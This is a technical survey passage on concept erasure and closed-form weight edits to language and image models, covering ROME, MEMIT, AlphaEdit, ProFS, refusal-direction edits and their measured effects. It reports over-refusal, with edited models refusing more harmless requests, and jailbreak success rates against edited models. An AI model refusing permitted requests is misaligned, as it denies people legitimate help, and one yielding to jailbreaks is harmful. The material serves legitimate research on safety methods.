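Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, seeks independence by repeatedly training a small network to reduce a measure of statistical dependence, including nonlinear dependence. After each round, it rearranges the result so that useful information is easier to preserve in the next. The problem has no closed-form solution. Nonlinear attackers performed close to chance in the experiments, but these test results do not prove a guarantee about the trained network.

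In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to produce an erased vector from each activation, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from that vector and the concept's value. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the erased vector is independent of the concept across the whole population, then no classifier can learn the concept from the vector alone, and the vector keeps as much other information as possible. The first conclusion restates the independence assumption, so the theorem's contribution is to show that no other information is lost.

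It also assumes that the concept and some other content independent of it together determine each activation, and that both can be recovered from the activation. That assumption fails for the X-rays, where the diagnosis is part of the other content and is strongly associated with the tube. Training uses finite samples and, as Simai and colleagues acknowledge, may never reach the ideal conditions. The practical results are still strong. On BERT's activations for biographies, attackers identified gender about 56% of the time, close to chance, while a classifier identified the profession 74% of the time. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy was 56% and 61% with two versions of Obliviator.

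Even perfect independence would protect only against someone who sees nothing but the erased vector. He et al. illustrate this with two fair coins. If the erased vector records only whether the coins match, it is independent of the second coin, but anyone who also knows how the first coin landed can work out the second.

### Why later layers fall outside the proof

LEACE's proof covers a linear predictor that takes only the erased vector as input, is scored by a convex loss, and is used on data with the same class means as the fitting data. The later layers of a transformer don't fit this description. The guarantee survives any number of linear steps, because multiplying by a matrix preserves equal class means, but it can fail at the first nonlinear step. In the example with class A at −1 and +1 and class B at 0, two ReLU units can compute max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). Their sum is |x|, which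 is 1 for class A and 0 for class B, so the next matrix can recover the concept by adding them.

Attention can also recover an erased concept, because it combines the vectors of several tokens. As with the coins, two vectors can each be independent of a concept but reveal it together.

Erasing a concept at every layer narrows these routes without closing them. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. They fitted the erasers in order from the first layer to the last, since each one changes the activations that later layers receive. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69, so the model evidently depended on linear information about parts of speech. But each layer can still compute a nonlinear function of its input and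 use the result before the next eraser is applied.

An existing layer is also less of a threat than a classifier trained to find the concept, since it may never have learned to compute anything like |x|. Whether it has depends on that model's weights and can't be determined from the class means. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with such erasers in place would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

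## Can an edit be proved to leave other knowledge unchanged?

Someone who corrects one fact in a language model usually wants the model to keep all its other facts. The methods in this section edit MLP output matrices. Each matrix W maps a key k to a value Wk. To store a new fact, an edit Δ must change the output for one key k by r, the new value minus the old one, so Δk = r. If the columns of K₀ are the keys to protect, the same edit changes their outputs by ΔK₀. The leakage is the Frobenius norm of this unwanted change.

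### Preservation as a penalty

ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, requires Δk = r exactly and makes the leakage as small as possible. Solving this constrained least-squares problem with a Lagrange multiplier gives ΔC = ukᵀ, where C = K₀K₀ᵀ and the condition Δk = r determines the vector u. If C has an inverse, the edit is

Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C is the covariance of the protected keys, up to scale and without subtracting their mean. Multiplying k by C⁻¹ shrinks its components along directions that are common among those keys, so the edit responds mainly to what is unusual about k. Substituting the formula into ΔK₀ gives a leakage of ‖r‖/√(kᵀC⁻¹k). This is the smallest leakage possible for any edit with Δk = r, but it is never zero.

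The original derivation assumes that training has made W the best least-squares fit to the keys and values it stores. The result holds without that assumption if the aim is only to preserve the layer's current outputs.

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and the required changes as the columns of R, MEMIT minimises

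w‖ΔK₀‖² + ‖ΔK₁ − R‖²

where w is the weight on preservation. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(wC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as strict and relaxed versions of the same objective. For a single fact, MEMIT's edit at any one layer is ROME's edit multiplied by q/(1 + q), where q = kᵀC⁻¹k/w. A larger w therefore reduces the leakage, but the edit also stores less of the new fact. MEMIT averages kkᵀ over its sample instead of summing it, and typically sets w to 15,000.

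The penalty works well for single facts. Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, in 7,500 test cases. They then prompted the model about related subjects whose facts should not have changed. The model preferred the correct answer for 75.4% of these prompts, compared with 78.1% before editing. After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the same facts, the figure was 40.4%, or 70.3% with a cap on how far each weight could move.

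### Preservation as a constraint

AlphaEdit replaces the penalty with a constraint. Fang and colleagues multiply the change by an orthogonal projector P for which PK₀ = 0. Then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

for any Δ at all. To build P, they find the eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues are zero, make them the columns of a matrix U, and set P = UUᵀ. This works because Cx = 0 implies xᵀCx = ‖K₀ᵀx‖² = 0, so x is orthogonal to every protected key. Using C also saves memory. It has one row and one column for each entry of a key, while K₀ has 100,000 columns. P depends only on the protected keys, so an editor can compute it once and reuse it for different facts.

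Since the constraint takes care of preservation, Fang and colleagues drop the leakage penalty and only fit the new facts while keeping the edit small. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, rearrange the solution for a batch into a form that, for one fact, becomes

ΔP = r(Pk)ᵀ / (‖Pk‖² + ρ)

where ρ is the weight on the size of the edit, which is 1 in AlphaEdit's published formula. The new key receives only a fraction ‖Pk‖²/(‖Pk‖² + ρ) of the change it needs, but the protected outputs stay exactly the same whatever ρ is. As ρ approaches zero, the edit meets its target exactly.

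The same projector can also constrain gradient steps, and Fang and colleagues took the technique from work on training networks. In both cases, the identity covers only one layer's outputs for a sample of keys.

### What protection costs

Suppose the only protected key is (1, 0) and the new key is k = (0.6, 0.8). The projector keeps the second entry and removes the first, so Pk = (0, 0.8) and ‖Pk‖² = 0.64. With ρ = 0, the edit is

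ΔP = r(0, 0.8)/0.64 = r(0, 1.25)

The edit adds r × (1.25 × 0.8) = r for the new key, as required, and nothing for (1, 0). With ρ = 1, it would still add nothing for (1, 0), but it would add only 0.64/1.64, or 39%, of r for the new key.

Without protection, the smallest edit is r(0.6, 0.8), which has norm ‖r‖ because the new key k has length one. This edit would change the output for (1, 0) by 0.6r. The protected edit has norm ‖r‖/0.8 = 1.25‖r‖, because the unprotected part of k has length 0.8.

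That rule holds for any edit D with DK₀ = 0 and Dk = r. Only Pk, the unprotected part of k, contributes to Dk, so r = DPk. Therefore ‖r‖ ≤ ‖D‖‖Pk‖, which means the norm of D is at least ‖r‖/‖Pk‖. Gradient training under the same two conditions couldn't find an edit with a norm below this bound either.

The table shows how the downside grows as a new key of length one approaches the protected key. The last two columns are multiples of ‖r‖.

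| Angle between the keys | Length of Pk | Norm of the protected edit | Change for (1, 0) without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 53° (the example) | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| 30° | 0.5 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 10° | 0.17 | 5.8 | 0.98 |
| 1° | 0.017 | 57 | 1.00 |

Protecting some keys exactly can disturb keys outside the protected set more than an unconstrained edit would. In the example, the protected edit changes the output for the unprotected key (0, 1) by 1.25r, while the ordinary edit changes it by only 0.8r. At an angle of 10°, the protected edit changes it by 5.8r.

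If the new key is a linear combination of protected keys, Pk = 0 and no edit can meet both conditions. This can make it impossible to protect other facts about the same subject in this way. In the GPT-style models that ROME and MEMIT edit, a token's key depends only on the text up to that token. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was built in" therefore produce the same key at "Needle", where ROME would make its edit. Whatever the edit adds there to change the location, it also adds when someone asks about the building's history.

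ROME is designed to limit this when it chooses the new value, by penalising changes in how the model continues a phrase such as "The Space Needle is a". The penalty doesn't always work. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, it generated text stating that Microsoft had long used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

### Why the exact null space is usually empty

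The null space of C is the set of vectors that C sends to zero. C is the sum of kkᵀ over all protected keys k, and it has full rank once the sample contains as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries. According to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025), that number is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J, whereas MEMIT originally used about 44 million keys per layer. AlphaEdit uses fewer keys than MEMIT did, but still far more than the number required for either model.

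*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) notes that C typically has full rank in practice. When it does, its null space contains only the zero vector, so P is zero and AlphaEdit's constraint can be satisfied exactly only by leaving the weights unchanged. ROME's formula, by contrast, requires C to have full rank because it uses C's inverse.

AlphaEdit therefore counts eigenvalues below a threshold as zero. Fang and colleagues give the threshold as 0.01, and Liu and colleagues give it as 0.02. Lyu and colleagues explain that a threshold is necessary because the computed eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. But an eigenvalue of 0.01 is too large to be a rounding error, so some protected keys have a component in a direction that the edit may use.

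We can bound the resulting leakage. Let D = ΔP be the edit that the editor actually applies, and let uᵢ and λᵢ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of C. Since C = K₀K₀ᵀ, the squared leakage is

‖DK₀‖² = trace(DCDᵀ) = Σ λᵢ‖Duᵢ‖²

The projector makes Duᵢ = 0 for every eigenvalue above the threshold, so only the discarded eigenvalues, the ones counted as zero, contribute to the sum. For these, ‖Duᵢ‖ is at most the spectral norm ‖D‖₂, the most that D can stretch a vector of length one. Hence

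leakage ≤ ‖D‖₂ × √(sum of the discarded eigenvalues)

This bound holds for an edit that inserts any number of facts, but it can be loose. A single-fact edit has rank one, so it can't stretch every discarded direction by the full amount at once, and its leakage is at most ‖D‖₂√τ, where τ is the threshold. For example, if an editor uses a threshold of 0.02 and discards 5,000 eigenvalues averaging 0.005, the general bound is 5‖D‖₂ and the single-fact bound is about 0.14‖D‖₂.

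If C is an average over the sample instead of a sum, both formulas bound the root-mean-square change per key. The total over 100,000 keys could then be about 316 times as large, so a threshold means little unless the editor states how C was scaled.

If we add a second protected key, (0, 0.1), to the earlier example, C has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and its true null space contains only the zero vector. With a threshold of 0.02, the projector and the edit r(0, 1.25) are the same as before. The output for (1, 0) still doesn't change, but the output for (0, 0.1) changes by 0.125r. The bound is 1.25‖r‖ × √0.01 = 0.125‖r‖, which equals the size of this change.

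ROME can also handle this case, because C now has an inverse. Its edit is about r(0.009, 1.243), which changes the two protected outputs by 0.009r and 0.124r. The total leakage is 0.1246‖r‖, slightly less than AlphaEdit's, because ROME's edit has the least leakage of any that fully inserts the new fact. When C has full rank, a projector can concentrate the leakage on fewer directions, but it can't bring the total below ROME's unless the edit stores less of the fact. This makes it less surprising that Liu and colleagues, who measured leakage over a long run of edits, often found more with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT.

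Raising the threshold gives the edit more directions to use, which lengthens Pk and allows a smaller edit, but the additional directions have larger eigenvalues.

### Protecting a short list exactly

An editor can keep a true null space by protecting fewer keys than a key has entries. It is then possible to prove that an edit leaves the whole model's output unchanged on listed prompts. For each layer to be edited, the editor includes in K₀ the keys of every token in those prompts. The first edited layer then gives the same outputs as before for these tokens, so the next edited layer receives the same inputs and again produces protected keys. Repeating the argument through the last edited layer shows that the model's next-token probabilities on those prompts don't change, apart from rounding.

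Five hundred prompts of 12 tokens produce at most 6,000 keys per layer, which leaves at least 10,384 of GPT-J's 16,384 dimensions free for edits. The editor would have to add the answer's tokens to the list to protect the full answer as well as its first token.

The list can't grow much longer without causing problems. Gupta and colleagues tried ROME-style edits on GPT-2 XL with a sample of only about 6,400 keys, roughly the number of entries in each key. After single edits, the model preferred the new fact in 50.4% of cases, down from 99.9%, and the score for related facts fell from 65.6% to 49.1%. This is probably because so small a sample barely covers some directions, and C⁻¹ then makes the edit very large in those directions. With twice as many keys, the results were almost as good as with 44 million.

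### Keys outside the sample, and the choice of layer and token

Even with an exact null space, a single edit with ρ = 0 changes the output for a key k′ outside the sample by r × (Pk·Pk′)/‖Pk‖². The change is zero if the unprotected parts of the two keys, Pk and Pk′, are orthogonal, and large if they point the same way and Pk′ is long.

A representative sample does support a weaker claim. If new prompts produce keys with nearly the same covariance as the sample, the mean squared change for new keys will be close to that for the protected ones. The claim covers only the average, so a particular fact can still change a great deal. It also no longer holds if users' prompts involve subjects or styles missing from the sample.

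AlphaEdit's own tests showed changes of this kind. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the correct answer about related subjects 67.9% of the time, down from 89.5% before editing. After the same edits with MEMIT, the figure was 51.6%. The projector evidently helped, but leakage and unprotected keys may both have contributed to the remaining drop.

A fact can also have more than one key. MEMIT has to store "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" because the two sentences have different subjects. Protecting the key for one sentence doesn't automatically protect the key for the other.

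The algebra also can't show that the editor has chosen the right layer and token. Meng and colleagues chose theirs by experiment. They added noise to the model's representation of a subject, restored internal states one at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. On average across 1,000 statements, the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token mattered most, and ROME's edits also worked best there. But for "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters it was "Mitsubishi".

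If an editor protects only the keys at the last token of such names, the identity still holds for those keys, but the model may retrieve the facts through other keys. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) likewise makes the guarantee conditional on finding the right token and module. Sampling every token of ordinary text, as ROME does for its covariance, reduces this risk for the facts to be kept. The editor must still choose a token and layer for the new fact, and a poor choice can leave the old answer in place while every protected output stays exactly the same.

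## How do closed-form edits compare with fine-tuning as safety measures?

The proofs so far concern what individual layers compute. A safety measure must also make a model's outputs less harmful without damaging its other abilities, and only experiments can show whether edits do this better than fine-tuning. Few researchers have compared the two directly, and the results depend on the fine-tuning data and how carefully the researchers chose the fine-tuning settings.

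### Toxic text, small samples and wrong labels

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, Dey and colleagues, 2025) compares an edit called ProFS with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common kind of safety fine-tuning. DPO trains a model on pairs of texts to raise the probability of the preferred text relative to the other.

ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) uses the same pairs, here each a toxic and a non-toxic sentence. At each layer from the middle of the model upwards, it subtracts the non-toxic sentence's activation from the toxic one's. It then removes each difference's component along the average non-toxic activation, which mostly reflects common words. A singular value decomposition finds the k perpendicular directions that account for most of what is left, with k = 2 for GPT-2 and 10 for larger models. With these directions as the columns of U,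 the edit replaces the layer's MLP output matrix W with (I − UUᵀ)W.

As with other partial edits, the proof covers only the edited matrices. The attention layers and earlier MLPs can still write along the removed directions.

Uppaal and colleagues measured toxicity by giving five models prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and scoring the continuations with a classifier. ProFS used 500 pairs and DPO used 2,000.

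| Model | Toxicity before (%) | After DPO | After ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5 | 36.4 | 30.4 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 33.5 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5 | 45.3 | 43.5 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3 | 43.7 | 37.4 |

ProFS did better than DPO on every model except the instruction-tuned Mistral. But it raised GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) from 29.7 to 32.5, while DPO raised it only to 29.9. In the four larger models, ProFS changed the average score on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks by less than one point.

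Uppaal and colleagues tuned ProFS, using cross-validation to choose its number of directions, but ran DPO with default settings. DPO penalizes moving away from the original model, and at the default settings it barely changed GPT-2's perplexity. A weaker penalty might have removed more toxicity while raising perplexity about as much as ProFS did.

ProFS's advantage over DPO is clearest when data is scarce. With 50 pairs, ProFS reduced GPT-2's toxicity to 30.6%, while DPO left it at 47.4%. With 500 pairs, ProFS reached 26.8% and DPO 37.6%, and DPO did no better with 1,000. ProFS took 16 seconds on one GPU and DPO took 187, though both are quick for a model of this size.

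ProFS also tolerates mislabelled pairs. Swapping the labels of pair i changes its difference vector tᵢ to −tᵢ. The directions that ProFS removes depend only on the sum of tᵢtᵢᵀ over all pairs, and (−tᵢ)(−tᵢ)ᵀ = tᵢtᵢᵀ, so the edit is provably unchanged if the average non-toxic activation stays fixed. In practice, swapped labels change that average slightly. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the labels of half the pairs, toxicity after ProFS rose only from 26.8% to 28.2%, while toxicity after DPO rose from 37.6% to 51.4%, which is worse than the original model.

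ProFS is robust to wrong labels because it hardly uses the labels. It removes whatever separates the two sentences in each pair, so swapping every label would produce nearly the same edit. DPO relies on the labels to determine which text to prefer, and they carry no information about this when half of them are wrong. The proof doesn't help if the pairs differ in something other than toxicity, such as topic.

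Another test shows why a low toxicity score isn't enough. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step that protects the average non-toxic activation, GPT-2's toxicity fell to 9.9%, but its perplexity rose to 94.9 and it wrote nonsense. The projection identity held just as well for this model.

### Is the edit a cleaner training step?

Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS resembles a single step of DPO with the noise removed. They consider a simplified model in which the probability of the next token y is proportional to exp(w_yᵀWx), where x is an activation and w_y is a vector for that token. Up to a constant factor, the gradient for the first DPO step is then the average over all pairs of

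w₊x₊ᵀ − w₋x₋ᵀ

where the plus signs refer to the toxic text and the minus signs to the non-toxic text. They assume that x₊ is the sum of a common-word part, a toxic part, a context part and noise. The non-toxic x₋ has the same context part but no toxic part.

ProFS needs less data than DPO, plausibly because the shared context cancels exactly in the difference x₊ − x₋. The singular value decomposition then separates the toxic directions from the remaining noise. The context doesn't cancel in DPO's gradient, because a different token vector multiplies it in each term, so DPO needs many pairs to average it out.

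However, the argument doesn't show that the two methods make the same change. In the simplified gradient, the toxic activations appear as row vectors, which determine which inputs a weight change responds to. The matching projection would be W(I − UUᵀ), which removes toxic directions from the layer's input, but ProFS removes them from its output. The argument also covers only the first of many training steps.

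Uppaal and colleagues also compared the two methods in GPT-2 itself by measuring what share of the first DPO gradient's norm lay in the subspace that ProFS removes. The share was well above that for a random matrix and grew with the number of pairs, but it stayed below one half at every layer. The two methods therefore overlap, but most of the first DPO step lies outside that subspace.

### Refusing more, and refusing too much

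Other edits are meant to make a model refuse more harmful requests. ROSI (Rank-One Safety Injection), by Abu Shairah and colleagues, changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that its output shifts along an estimated refusal direction. As noted earlier, the shift may be away from refusal for some inputs.

Sun and colleagues choose a separate strength for each attention head and MLP neuron in their method, Steer2Edit. For a component with output weights W, their formula simplifies to

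W′ = (I + (λ/‖Wᵀd‖)ddᵀ)W

This directional edit multiplies the component's projection onto d by 1 + λ/‖Wᵀd‖ for every input. The strength λ is positive if the component's average output points along d, negative if it points the other way, and zero if the alignment is weak. Sun and colleagues prove that their λ maximises total alignment with d minus penalties that keep the edits few and small. This doesn't prove that refusals will increase. If a component usually pushes towards refusal but pushes against it for a particular prompt, a positive λ makes it push against refusal harder for that prompt.

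In Llama 2 7B Chat, Steer2Edit raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 49.9% to 88.2%, averaged over two kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals). Average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. The model also refused 66.4% of test requests that sounded dangerous but were harmless, up from 60.1%.

ROSI had smaller side effects. Abu Shairah and colleagues applied it to nine models with safety training, using 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for each. All nine refused more harmful requests afterwards, with Yi-6B-Chat rising from 81.3% to 99.5%. In seven models, compliance with harmless requests fell by less than two percentage points or not at all, but in the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, it fell from 98.6% to 91.4%. Jailbreaks remained a problem. On one collection of them, the success rate against Qwen2.5-7B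 was still 36.7%, down from 90.7%.

The result also depends on estimating the direction well. Abu Shairah and colleagues applied ROSI to models that developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. One of these models refused 50.0% of harmful requests before the edit. When the researchers estimated the direction while a system prompt told the model to refuse such requests, the edited model refused 86.0% of them after the prompt was removed. When they used the same formula but estimated the direction without the system prompt, the edited model refused only 33.6%.

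Abu Shairah and colleagues say that ROSI is about as robust as approaches based on fine-tuning and uses far fewer resources. But their experiments don't test this claim, because they don't include a model fine-tuned to refuse more.

Sun and colleagues compare Steer2Edit with fine-tuning, but the comparison isn't fair. They computed the edit's direction from the difference between refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. They fine-tuned models on only those refusals, so the models had no examples of when to answer. Training all the weights made the models refuse more, but they also refused harmless questions, while rank-one LoRA had almost no effect. Sun and colleagues also searched a grid of 125 settings for Steer2Edit, followed by a finer grid, and describe no such search for fine-tuning.

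The test requests also resembled those used to make the edit. Both came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, although Sun and colleagues kept the test data separate and added jailbreak text to it. ROSI's evaluation is broader in this respect, using a separate set of 550 harmful requests and several collections of jailbreaks.

Sun and colleagues also adapted AlphaEdit, with activations for harmless prompts as the protected keys. Llama 2's refusal rate rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%, and its accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly changed. They conclude that null-space constraints are too restrictive for this purpose. But they used AlphaEdit on a single MLP layer and Steer2Edit on attention heads and neurons throughout the model, so the constraint may not explain the difference.

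### Safety in other languages

The most direct comparison with safety fine-tuning is in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, whose edit changes only the weights of neurons that respond much more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. Let the columns of K₁ be a layer's inputs for harmful requests in various languages, and let R be the change that would give these neurons the activations they have for the same requests in English. With K₀ as the inputs for harmless requests, the edit minimises

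‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + γ‖ΔK₀‖² + ρ‖Δ‖²

over all changes Δ of rank at most r. Without the rank limit, the solution is M = RK₁ᵀQ⁻¹, where Q = K₁K₁ᵀ + γK₀K₀ᵀ + ρI. To impose the limit, factor Q as LLᵀ, keep only the r largest singular values of ML, and multiply the result by L⁻¹ on the right. The paper proves that no other change of rank r gives a lower total.

The second term, which the paper calls a null-space constraint, is a penalty like MEMIT's rather than a hard constraint, so it doesn't rule out leakage. The objective also leaves out the neurons' nonlinear activation function, so the solution is optimal only for a linear approximation of the layer.

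The paper compares the edit with MPO, a preference-based fine-tuning method that transfers safety from English to other languages. The next table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to 313 harmful questions, averaged over English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Bengali and Hebrew.

| Model | Original | Edit | MPO | MPO and edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.5 | 19.8 | 21.1 | 15.6 |
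| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.5 | 8.2 | 10.3 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 61.6 | 47.3 | 33.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 22.7 | 12.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 1.3 |

The edit did better on both Llama models and MPO did better on all five Qwen models, sometimes by a wide margin. Combining them gave the lowest rate for six of the seven models, which suggests they partly correct different failures. An edit of this kind may be more useful as an addition to fine-tuning than as a replacement for it.

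The averages obscure some weak results in the languages where safety most needs improvement. In Bengali, the edit reduced Qwen2.5 1.5B's unsafe answers from 182 to 152, while MPO reduced them to 54. In Hebrew, the edit slightly increased the number of unsafe answers from both Llama models.

MPO also changed other abilities more than the edit did. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on multilingual mathematics from 32.0% to 38.4% but lowered its accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 49.4% to 47.2%. The edit changed both by less than half a percentage point. The smallest Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 7.8% to 5.3% with the edit and to 4.8% with MPO.

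The test questions came from a different collection than the requests used to make the edit, so this tests generalisation better than reusing one collection would. But the same model translated both sets, so they may share a style that real speakers of these languages don't use.

### Larger models

Some edits have less effect on larger models. ROSI cut the success rate of one collection of jailbreaks by 54 percentage points on Qwen2.5-7B, but by 37 points on the 14B model and only 11 on the 32B model, where 72.6% of attacks still succeeded. The cuts were also smaller on the 0.5B and 3B models, at 33 and 32 points, so the effect doesn't simply shrink with size.

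The activations of the 14B and 32B models have the same number of dimensions, so Abu Shairah and colleagues could swap the models' refusal directions. The 32B model's direction worked better in the 14B model than that model's own direction, and only 34.5% of attacks succeeded. The 14B model's direction helped the 32B model less, and 76.9% of attacks still succeeded. A poorly estimated direction is therefore probably not the main reason the edit worked poorly on the 32B model. The larger model may rely more on other directions, or it may have needed a stronger edit.

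Steer2Edit also raised refusals under jailbreaks in Llama 2 70B Chat, from 66.6% to 97.0%. But average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 51.8% to 35.7%, a loss of 16 points compared with 7.5 in the 7B version. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also processes images, refusals rose from 73.9% to 98.2% and accuracy hardly changed. The accuracy loss evidently depends on which model is edited as well as on its size.

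### Erasing concepts from image generators

A text-to-image diffusion model gradually turns random noise into a picture. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention matrices feed these vectors into the part of the model that produces the image. Editing these matrices can stop the model from drawing a chosen character or person.

An earlier closed-form method, UCE (Unified Concept Editing), makes the matrices treat a target such as Snoopy like a more general concept such as a dog. If the columns of C₁ are target vectors, those of C∗ are their replacements and those of C₀ are concepts to keep, UCE minimises

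‖(W + Δ)C₁ − WC∗‖² + ‖ΔC₀‖²

This is MEMIT's objective with a preservation weight of 1, C₁ and C₀ as the keys, and W(C∗ − C₁) as the required change. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this objective generally leaves some change in the concepts to keep, and that this change accumulates as more concepts are erased.

Li and colleagues' method, SPEED, instead requires ΔC₀ = 0. As with language models, a long list of protected concepts leaves little or no null space for the edit. They therefore shorten the list by computing an edit that only erases the targets, measuring how far it moves each concept to be kept, and protecting only those that move more than average. They then add variations of these concepts to cover related prompts.

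SPEED's filter drops some concepts, which makes an exact guarantee possible for those that remain. But the filter measures the effect of an unconstrained edit, and SPEED applies a constrained one. The constrained edit may need to be larger, and it could move some of the dropped concepts further than the unconstrained edit would.

For prompts that the constraint fully covers, the guarantee is easier to extend to the final output in an image generator than in a language model. The edit doesn't change the text encoder, so it doesn't change the vectors that enter the cross-attention matrices. If Δ gives zero for every vector that a prompt supplies, and for any that the generator uses for an empty prompt, the edited model will produce the same image as the original from the same starting noise, apart from rounding. However, SPEED represents each concept by a single vector, plus some vectors that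 are common to all prompts, so a user's full prompt may supply vectors that the constraint doesn't cover.

The constraint protects other concepts but doesn't guarantee that the target disappears, so researchers have to test whether it does. Li and colleagues report that SPEED erases its targets effectively and preserves other concepts better than earlier methods, whether it erases a few concepts or many.

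Closed-form edits have a considerable advantage in speed. Fine-tuning methods need a long time to erase many concepts precisely, whereas SPEED can erase 100 celebrities in five seconds. Li and colleagues estimate that this is about 350 times as fast as competitive methods.

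## Does the guarantee hold when a request is reworded?

Proofs about fact edits cover specific keys rather than meanings, so their guarantees may not hold when a question is reworded. If an edit satisfies Δk = r, a paraphrase is guaranteed to receive the full change r only if it also produces the key k. Likewise, a reworded question about a protected fact may produce keys that the editor didn't protect. The algebra still gives the exact size of the change for keys outside the proof.

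### How much of an edit reaches another key

Because P is an orthogonal projector, we can write the earlier formula for how a null-space edit with ρ = 0 affects another key k′ as

change for k′ = r × (kᵀPk′)/(kᵀPk)

The fraction is the share of the edit that transfers to k′. For ROME, C⁻¹ replaces P. If ρ is above zero, the change shrinks by the same factor for both keys.

In the earlier example, k = (0.6, 0.8) and P = diag(0, 1), which keeps only the second entry of a vector. Suppose a paraphrase produces k′ = (0.8, 0.6). Then kᵀPk′ = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and kᵀPk = 0.64, so three quarters of the edit transfers. The table gives the share that transfers for some other keys of length one.

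| Key k′ | Cosine similarity with k | Share of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 75% |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 | 35% |
| (0, 1) | 0.80 | 125% |
| (1, 0), the protected key | 0.60 | 0% |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −75% |

Ordinary similarity to k is a poor predictor of how much of the edit another key receives. The keys (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1) are equally similar to k, but the first receives about a third of the edit and the second receives more than k does. The key (0.8, −0.6) is orthogonal to k, yet it receives most of the edit with the opposite sign.

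The formula also gives a guarantee for nearby keys. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the share differs from 1 by at most ‖P(k′ − k)‖/‖Pk‖. For k′ = (0.8, 0.6), this bound is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which equals the share lost. However, a paraphrase may produce a key far from k, and an unrelated prompt may produce one close to it.

A fact edit can therefore miss a paraphrase, because too little of the change transfers for the new answer to overtake the old one, or affect a prompt that it shouldn't. A stronger edit doesn't solve both problems, since doubling r doubles the change for every key. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, formalise this for a simplified model in which a single attention layer connects the edit to the prediction. They derive a minimum similarity for paraphrases and a maximum for unrelated keys, and both limits fall in proportion as the inserted value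 grows.

### Which rewordings change the key

In a model that processes text from left to right, changing the words after the subject does not change the key at the subject, as with the Space Needle prompts. This guarantee covers only prompts that are identical up to and including the subject.

Most paraphrases also change the words before the subject. One benchmark pairs "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?", and the token "Stern" follows different text in each. The subject may change too, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia".

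Yan and colleagues measured how changing a request affects its key in Llama 2 7B. They used the similarity kᵀC⁻¹k′, which determines how much a ROME edit transfers from one key to another, and scaled it so that the original key scored 1. Rephrasing the subject generally reduced the score to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text reduced it to between 0.2 and 0.9.

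They also searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated prompts with similar keys. The closest match for "Michael Jordan" was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe", and for the BMW Z3 it was one ending in "The Toyota Celica". These matches show that keys partly reflect what kind of thing a subject is, as well as which one it is. They don't show directly that an unrelated prompt can match better than a paraphrase, because their scores weren't scaled in the same way as those for paraphrases.

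The model's answers also depended on the wording. ROME's new fact was the model's top answer for every original prompt, but for only 63.8% of paraphrased prompts and 61.0% of prompts with a rephrased subject. With the long unrelated text, it was the top answer 89.8% of the time.

### Edits that hold for every wording

Rewording a request doesn't break the guarantee of a full directional edit at the edited layer. The identity dᵀW′x = 0 holds for every x, so it holds for every paraphrase, language and jailbreak, including those nobody predicted.

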